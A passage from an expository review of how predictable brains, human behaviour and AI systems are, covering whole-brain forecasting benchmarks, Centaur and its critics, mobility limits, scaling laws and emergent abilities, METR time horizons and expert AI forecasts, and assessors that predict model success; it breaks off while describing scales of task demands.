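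A possible explanation is that a large burst follows a predictable course once it is under way, but its start is hard to predict. Independent firing has no such bursts, so it has less predictable structure in the short term and leaves less room for error later. When Fakhraei and colleagues scrambled the signals in a way that destroyed the relations between electrodes, the dependence on cortical state disappeared, so the trend must involve interactions between different parts of the cortex.

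The study measured how well a linear model could forecast the signal, which is narrower than the "intrinsic" predictability in its title. A nonlinear model might have done better, particularly in synchronous states, where nonlinear effects are probably strong. The rats were also under anaesthesia, so the results may not apply to waking animals.

### Forecasting a whole brain for thirty seconds

The larval zebrafish is transparent and is currently the only vertebrate in which researchers can record almost every neuron in the brain at once. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) used calcium imaging to record 71,721 neurons in one fish for two hours, taking a complete image about every 0.9 seconds. The fish saw nine kinds of visual display, some of which responded to its attempts to swim. The paper then tested how well forecasting methods could predict the next 32 images, about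 half a minute of activity, from either the previous 4 images or the previous 256.

Lueckmann and colleagues compared these methods with two simple baselines. One predicted that each neuron would stay at its recent average, and the other predicted the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repetitions of the display. Most methods had lower average errors than the baselines, but not always by much. When the methods received only four images of the brain and had to predict 32 steps ahead, fewer than half of the runs beat the baseline that used earlier repetitions, so what was on the screen was often more useful for prediction than the brain's recent activity.

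A longer history improved forecasts of the more distant future. With a history of 256 images, several different methods performed almost equally well, including one that forecast each neuron only from its own past. This is surprising, because neurons influence one another. The methods probably had too little data to learn those influences, since the recording has about nine times as many neurons as moments in time. With so many neurons and so few moments, a method can easily find relations between neurons that exist only by chance.

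The best results from a short history of activity came from a method that worked directly on the three-dimensional video, without first reducing it to a list of neurons. Later the same year, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) described AI-written forecasting programs that used information from other neurons effectively. It also described a model that simulated each neuron's biophysics, which was competitive with the methods that used lists of neurons but did not beat the video method.

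Nobody knows how close any of these forecasts is to the best possible one, because estimating a noise ceiling requires repeated trials, and the fish's brain never returned to exactly the same state. Some of the error may also come from influences that Lueckmann and colleagues did not record, such as smells and sounds.

### What a wiring diagram adds

A wiring diagram of a brain, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, so it might help with the zebrafish problem by ruling out most of the spurious relations between neurons. But the roundworm *C. elegans* shows that anatomy can also mislead. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986.

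In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release molecules that act outside synapses and can carry signals between cells with no direct connection. The measured map of signals predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

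Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) had more success with anatomy in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built an artificial network with the connections of 64 types of neuron in the fruit fly's visual system. The wiring diagram did not give the properties of individual cells and synapses, so they adjusted these until the network could detect motion in videos. They used no recordings of neural activity for this, yet the network's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The network predicted properties such as which direction of motion a cell prefers, not the cell's exact response on a given trial.

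The unknown properties matter even in a simple circuit. Suppose a neuron excites itself through a loop, and its activity at each step is $g$ times its activity at the previous step. The wiring diagram shows the loop but not the value of $g$. After 20 steps, the activity falls to 12% of its starting value if $g$ is 0.9, but grows almost sevenfold if $g$ is 1.1. A short recording of the neuron would show which value is correct.

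Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) generalised this point in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They simulated a "teacher" network and trained a "student" with the same wiring but unknown cell properties. Even when the student learned to perform the same task, its neurons often behaved differently from the teacher's. When it was also trained on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student could predict the activity of the rest. In a real brain, the recordings may also have to compensate for biology missing from the student's equations, such as the worm's signals outside synapses.

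The success with the fly is consistent with this theory. The fly's visual system repeats the same few types of cell across the field of view, so a few unknown properties determine the behaviour of thousands of neurons. Researchers also had a good idea of what task the circuit performs. Most brain circuits probably have neither advantage.

### Claims of whole-brain emulation

A whole-brain emulation would be a simulation accurate enough to reproduce what a particular brain does. Existing whole-brain models fall well short of this. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly using its wiring diagram and simplified model cells. They activated the simulated taste neurons and, from the model's response, correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding.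 They tested the model on circuits for feeding and grooming, but not on the moment-to-moment activity of the whole brain.

Models trained on recordings are instead limited by what the recordings capture. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a step towards a "digital twin" of the mouse visual system, but acknowledge that it covers only parts of that system, and only while the animal passively watches a screen. TRIBE v2 covers the whole human cortex, but only at the resolution of fMRI, which cannot separate individual neurons.

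A convincing test would require a wiring diagram and a long recording from the same animal, plus test conditions left out of the model's training. The zebrafish in ZAPBench may eventually make this possible. Lueckmann and colleagues reserved one of the nine visual displays for testing, and after the recording they imaged the fish's brain with an electron microscope in enough detail to trace individual synapses. In 2025, specialists were still correcting the automated reconstruction of its wiring.

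## How accurately can human behaviour be predicted?

An observer can often predict a person's behaviour without measuring their brain, using the person's habits and earlier answers or what other people did in the same situation. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the behaviour and on how far ahead the observer is looking. Chaos may make it impossible to predict distant decisions exactly, but most predictions probably fail long before that limit because the observer lacks information.

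### Consistency as a benchmark

A prediction score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with, such as the score from always guessing the most common answer. It also helps to know how consistent each person's behaviour is. If someone answers the same question differently on different days, an observer who knows only the question can't always predict the answer.

How consistently a person makes the same choice is a useful benchmark for predicting their behaviour, but predictions can be more accurate than the person is consistent. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee on a random 80% of mornings. His choices on any two mornings will match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%, but an observer who always predicts tea will be right 80% of the time. If she divided her accuracy by his consistency to express it as a share of what is achievable, she would get 118%.

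A person's consistency is hard to measure by asking the same question twice. People who remember their first answer may repeat it and look more consistent than they are. With a longer gap between the two questions, they may change their minds, which makes them look less predictable than they were at either time.

### Reading a choice from a brain scan

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) tested whether brain activity reveals a choice before the person is aware of making it. Participants lay in an fMRI scanner and watched letters change twice a second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right hand, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They reported making nearly 90% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

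The researchers trained a program to tell left choices from right ones using patterns of activity in each part of the brain. Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one further back in the parietal cortex, carried information about the choice seven seconds before the decision. Since fMRI signals lag behind neural activity, the activity may have occurred up to ten seconds before the decision.

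Participants pressed both buttons equally often, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Predictions from the early signals were more accurate than this, but by at most about ten percentage points. Even 60% accuracy would only reduce the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.97. Such a small improvement can be statistically significant over many trials but almost useless for predicting a single choice.

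It is also misleading to treat the seven seconds as a forecast, because the analysis counted backwards from a decision that had already happened. Someone watching the scanner live would not know that a decision was seven seconds away. The program could predict the timing at most five seconds ahead, and mainly from other brain regions. The early activity may also reflect a slight leaning that the person can still resist. In a press release on the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether it can still reverse a choice that the early activity has prepared.

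### Choices in psychology experiments

Predictions from behaviour alone can be much better, at least for the next choice in a familiar experiment. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, which they made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available LLM, on the Psych-101 dataset. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the dataset contains over ten million decisions by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments, which range from risky gambles to moral dilemmas. Centaur reads the instructions and a written record of what the participant has seen and chosen so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

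Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it mainly with cognitive models, small sets of equations that describe how people learn or decide in a particular task. Bowers and colleagues, who criticise Centaur in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, acknowledge that it predicted choices better than the existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that Centaur also outperformed these models on some tasks that were not in its training data.

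The comparison probably favours Centaur slightly. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers usually fit a cognitive model to each participant's earlier choices and test it on that person's later ones, so cognitive models are at a disadvantage when tested on new participants. Centaur had also been trained on other participants' data from the same experiments.

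Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task, but it fell behind them on other tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the record of past choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always pick the option labelled J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it had only the past choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues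 and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The misleading order to always answer J is a weaker test than it looks, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the record that followed the order showed a participant who kept ignoring it. A human observer with the same record would not have predicted J every time either. Centaur also did best with the original text, so it must make some use of the context.

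Live Science asked Binz and colleagues to comment on Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but received no response before publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the findings don't refute the broader programme but do shift the burden of proof.

If the only goal is prediction, a model can reasonably use past choices, because people repeat themselves. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. That is a serious criticism of Centaur as a theory of the mind, but a much milder one of its use for prediction. The problem for prediction is that a shortcut may stop working when the situation changes.

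### Predicting the next choice and simulating a person

In a hypothetical game with two slot machines, one pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap without warning after 50 of the 100 rounds. A player picks the first machine 55 times, notices the change, and picks the second for the remaining 45 rounds. An observer who always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right in 98 of 99 cases and miss only the switch. But a player who always repeated the last choice would never switch machines.

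Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on such a game, and it predicted the next choice better than the original Llama did. When each model played by itself, with its own choices added to the record, Centaur adapted to the swap less well than Llama. In some runs Centaur stayed with the first machine throughout, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The target behaviour came from a simulated learner, so the tests with human data are more informative.

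In one test, people chose between two machines and knew whether they had one free choice or six. With six, they more often gave up the option that looked best to learn about the other, since they had time to use what they learned. Centaur predicted individual choices about as well as a specialised model, but did not show this pattern when it made the choices itself. The other test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which participants work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. This test was not in Centaur's training data, and a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them.

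One-step prediction is easier than simulation because the model receives the participant's real choice after every trial. In a simulation, the model bases each choice on its own earlier choices, so an early mistake carries forward. A high score for predicting the next choice is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could predict the next fifty.

Centaur also lacks some basic human limits. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics found it could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. Centaur had to generate behaviour in these tests, so the results are, again, stronger evidence against using it as a simulated person than against its predictions of a person's next choice.

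*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) proposes using such models to estimate the noise ceiling for behaviour in an experiment. But any one model's accuracy is only a lower bound on that ceiling, since a better model might predict more. Estimating the ceiling from repeated trials avoids this problem, though people remember earlier trials and get bored.

### Where people go

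In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of mobile-phone records to estimate how predictable people's movements are. Each record showed the phone tower nearest to a person when they used their phone, locating them to within an area of about 3 square kilometres. The final sample contained 45,000 people.

A typical person visited the areas of about 64 towers. If they moved among them at random, their location each hour would have an entropy of 6 bits. Taking into account how often, in what order and for how long people visited each place, Song and colleagues estimated the actual entropy at about 0.8 bits. They then used Fano's inequality, which converts an entropy $S$ and a number of locations $N$ into the highest possible accuracy $\Pi$:

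$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

Here $H(\Pi)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\Pi$. If an observer's best guess is right 93% of the time, whether it is right in a given hour carries 0.37 bits of uncertainty. In the other 7% of hours, the person could be at any of 63 other places, which adds at most $0.07 \times 5.98$, or 0.42 bits. The total is close to the measured entropy of 0.8 bits, so 93% is about the highest accuracy possible.

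The 93% is a theoretical limit, and Song and colleagues did not build a method that reached it. They did test a simple baseline that guesses the place where a person is most often found at that hour of the week. The baseline was right about 70% of the time on average and 90% at night, with dips around lunch and the journey home. The limit also rests on some extrapolation, because a typical person's records lacked a location for about 70% of the hours.

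The 93% limit applies only to predictions from a person's past locations, so an observer who could also read the person's calendar might do better. Predicting locations more precisely or further ahead would be harder. Many of the correct predictions are also trivial, since a person who is at home at 2 a.m. will usually still be there at 3 a.m.

Prediction methods can come close to the estimated limits on how predictable human movement is. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, estimated a maximum predictability of 88% for 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire. Simple models that predict a person's next location from the most recent ones were 87% accurate for one class of trajectories and 95% for another. The second figure can exceed 88% because it covers only part of the data. These models can only predict places a person has already visited.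 *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* treats visits to new places as a separate prediction problem.

### Life outcomes

Events in people's lives over several years are much harder to predict. In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The teams had data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and the age of nine. They also received the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for others.

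The best predictions explained about 20% of the variance in the child's school grades and in material hardship. They explained about 5% for the child's perseverance, eviction, job loss by a parent or other carer, and a carer's participation in job training. A benchmark model with only four variables did almost as well and beat many of the teams. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus the same outcome, or a similar one, measured when the child was nine.

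The teams used a variety of methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all did well on many of the same families and badly on a few others, especially those in which something unusual had happened. This suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods did. The outcomes aren't necessarily random, though, because the data omitted genetic and geographic information, among other things that could matter. Researchers can't measure a noise ceiling either, because they can't observe the same family going through the same six years more than once.

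A model that scores low on predicting a rare event can still be useful. Suppose 5% of families face eviction, and a perfectly calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to a tenth of all families and a 3.3% risk to the rest. The model has found a group with six times the risk of everyone else, but its explained variance is only about 0.05. A charity could use it to decide where to offer help, but if a landlord used it to reject tenants, four out of five of the families it flagged would not have faced eviction.

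### Groups, habits and rare decisions

An observer may be able to predict how many families will face eviction without knowing which ones. If 2,000 families each have an independent 5% risk, the expected number of evictions is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10. Individual surprises mostly cancel out in the total, as they do when neuroscientists add up the spikes of many neurons. But a shared shock, such as a recession, could raise every family's risk at once and make a forecast for the whole group badly wrong.

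Habits are easier to predict than rare decisions because the observer has seen them before. Three months of a person's phone records cover about a dozen Monday mornings. An observer trying to predict a first eviction or a change of career has no earlier examples from that person's life, so she has to rely on people who seem similar but may differ in ways she can't see.

Researchers who replace survey or experiment participants with language models also often need only the behaviour of a group. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice from experiments that each used 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The theories were judged by how well they predicted the probability of choosing one option over another, including in ten experiments with real people. According to the paper's subtitle, such theories "can generalize to humans". A simulator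 could help with this task even if its choices over a long game don't look human.

Predictions of group averages can still be wrong for unfamiliar tasks or topics. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found significant differences between where real and simulated users clicked on web pages, apps and graphs. It also cites earlier work in which language models closely matched survey answers that they could infer from past surveys, but failed to predict support for the war in Ukraine, which was a new topic.

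*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) suggests giving a simulator a person's age, gender, nationality and questionnaire scores so that it can reproduce individual differences, and recommends checking it continually against new human data. Those checks need to cover individuals as well as averages, because in the Fragile Families Challenge, far more detailed descriptions of each family were not enough to predict what would happen to it.

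## Can the abilities of a new AI model be forecast before it is trained?

A company planning a new language model would like to know what the model will be able to do before paying to train it. Unlike a person, an untrained model has no past behaviour to study, so the company can train smaller models with the same method and extrapolate from them, or extend a trend in the performance of earlier models. These forecasts can be very accurate for a model's average prediction error, but they are much less reliable for particular abilities.

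### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its size, training data and computation. A common form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average log loss on new text, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Researchers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. The term $A/N^a$ is the loss due to the model's limited size, and $B/D^b$ is the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, so it serves as an estimate of the entropy of the text. (Losses in this field are usually in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.)

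Suppose a developer has so much data that the last term is negligible, and its models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters reach losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by half as much as the one before, so the developer can forecast a loss of 1.9 at 10 billion parameters and 1.8 at 100 billion. All the improvements beyond 1 billion parameters add up to 0.4, so $E$ is 1.7.

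Small errors matter in such a calculation. If the third loss had been 2.12 instead of 2.10, the forecast for 100 billion parameters would be 1.85 and the estimate of $E$ would be 1.78. Real fits use many more than three models, partly for this reason.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the approach popular with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that loss fell smoothly with size, data and computation, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training*. They trained over 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. One of their fits was

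$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did better on most tests. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, it scored more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher, a margin that nobody could have calculated from the formula.

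OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over a much larger gap. OpenAI fitted a similar formula to small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from the run.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but they left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, which tested whether a model judges a gamble by its odds rather than its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

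### Sudden abilities

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while performance on a rare kind changes abruptly. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a larger model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens drops from 3 to 0.5, that drop lowers its average loss by only 0.00025.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. In the GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small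 ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the way researchers score the answers. An exact-match score counts an answer as correct only if every token is. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with an independent probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^{10}$:

| Accuracy per token, $p$ | Loss per token (bits) | Success on the whole answer |
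|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

A moderate rise in $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 thus lifts success from about 11% to 60%. The weakest model in the table would probably score zero on a test with 100 questions, so it would appear to have no ability when it had a little. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, and the improvement became much smoother. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the probabilities of individual tokens can therefore follow a predictable curve even where accuracy jumps.

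The metric probably explains many of the jumps, but a user who needs the whole answer to be right still sees the tool go from usually failing to usually working. Some jumps also persist under smoother scores, according to work cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025). The random seed can also determine whether a model of a given size learns a skill.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a definition by Du and colleagues based on a model's loss rather than its size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would help a forecaster who knew the loss at which an ability appears, but to learn that, she would first have to see a model cross it.

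Even a good forecast of $p$ may not be enough to predict the success rate, because errors are rarely independent. A model could have a per-token accuracy of 0.8 because it gets 80% of sums entirely right and every token wrong in the rest. Its success rate would then be 80%, not the 11% expected if errors were independent.

### From loss to performance on a task

Lourie and colleagues have since tested how often a model's loss predicts its performance on particular tasks. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple law closely. On the other tasks, as the loss improved, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely or showed no trend. The 39% is the share of tasks with a close fit, not the success rate of forecasts made in advance.

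One cause of failure is the choice of text that researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, both groups followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On a test of conversational questions, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better.

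Whether a trend appears also depends on the details of the experiment. On a set of common-sense questions, one project found that scores changed direction as models improved, while another found a clean trend. The two projects differed in several ways, including the number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one project saw no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal it. Better experiments could fix this last problem, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may overcome the others.

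Some results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a predictable curve in training computation alone, without using the loss as an intermediate step. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) also takes account of how much text the model receives with each question. Its fits held for models not used in the fitting, across a thousandfold range of computation. These findings are compatible with the 39%, because a scaling law can work well for the benchmarks and training recipe used to develop it and fail elsewhere.

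*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learned from published models how accuracy tends to change. On 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. However, the network needs already observed accuracies to make its predictions, so it can't forecast an ability that has shown no sign of emerging.

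Most scaling laws also cover only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that this later training often brings out latent abilities, and that models trained with similar amounts of computation can end up very different. A developer may therefore be able to predict the next model's loss quite precisely without knowing how well it will write software.

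### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress against calendar time instead of computation. It measures the difficulty of a task, usually in software, by how long a skilled person needs to finish it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If this continued, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade.

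In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row could hardly change, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the new tasks, although the models are mostly the same. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

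The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Yet the choice of trend affects a long-range forecast more than this uncertainty does. Going from 320 minutes to a month of work, or about 167 hours, takes five doublings. This would take 2.7 years if each doubling took 196 days, or 1.2 years if each took 89 days. If the true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be one doubling time later.

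GPT-6 Astra came out about 280 days after Opus 4.5. By then, the three doubling times for the new tasks implied horizons of about 14, 23 and 47 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, in METR's November 2026 update, Astra and other recent models could finish tasks about a work week long, with that length doubling every 3.6 months. The six-year trend was much too slow, and the recent one was roughly right, though the comparison is imprecise because METR had changed its tasks again. A forum post from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months is longer than 89 days but much shorter than seven months.

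A trend can also change when its causes change. METR studied whether Anthropic's own AI models were speeding up the company's research, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On Anthropic's benchmark index, its models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

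### How well experts have forecast AI

Experts could in principle foresee changes that a fitted line misses, but their record so far is poor, mostly because they expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts made in 2022 by experts and by superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

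Unexpectedly fast progress in AI would cause all four of these misses, so they are not independent. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not cautious about everything. Across all 38 questions with known answers, many unrelated to AI, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same pattern in newer surveys. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey in which experts forecast the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. According to a reader's comment under the post, the set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five, and a score from so few problems is imprecise.

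In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon, a stricter version of the measure, would be by the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours at the time, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended.

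In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) attributes his forecasting errors on the institute's panel to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. That was reasonable at the time, but progress turned out to be faster than he forecast.

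Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%.

### Benchmarks and real work

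Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a model will do work that is hard to score. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

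The gap also appears in ordinary research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The METR tasks that agents complete at a similar rate last about a work week, more than ten times as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar comparison at 80% success and finds that extrapolated benchmark figures are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

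Part of the gap comes from the way people measure time. Naam acknowledges that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. He also had to adjust OpenAI's figures for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. But differences in measurement would not explain why success varies so much between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A research manager could not have used a trend in average task length to predict which of these jobs she could hand over.

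## Can the responses and failures of an existing AI model be forecast?

Anyone with access to an existing model can test it, so forecasts can start from its own test results instead of a trend across other models. A user usually wants to know whether the model will handle a particular request. A developer about to release the model to millions of people may worry more about failures too rare to have appeared in testing. Both want to predict a property of the output rather than its exact wording, but they need quite different methods.

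### Success on a single question

A model's average score on a test is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems. Someone who knows only this score has to give every problem in the set a 79.8% chance of success, even if one is obviously easy and another obviously hard. These forecasts would be calibrated for the set as a whole, but they wouldn't separate the problems the model solves from those it gets wrong.

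*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes training a separate predictor, called an assessor, to forecast a model's performance. The assessor learns from the model's past results. Given a description of a request, it estimates the probability that the model's answer will be correct, safe or acceptable by some other measure, without reproducing the answer itself.

A good assessor can make an unreliable model useful. Suppose a model would answer 70 of a company's 100 daily questions correctly. A calibrated assessor gives 60 of the questions a 95% chance of success and the other 40 a chance of about 32%. If the company sends only the first group to the model, it can expect 57 correct answers out of 60. Its staff would answer the other 40, including about 13 that the model would have got right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which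 a system is both likely to succeed and reliably predictable.

A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so the developer has to look for a model that performs well and an assessor that predicts its results accurately. She can also run the assessor after the model has answered but before anyone uses the answer. Prediction is easier then because the assessor has the answer as input, but the company has already paid for the computation.

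### Scales of task demands

An assessor that learns from the raw text of questions may rely on wording that is typical of one benchmark and useless on others. Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each question demands on 18 scales they wrote, each running from 0 to 5 or above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, several areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. For example, a well-known psychology test asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moved it while Sally was away. This question may score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

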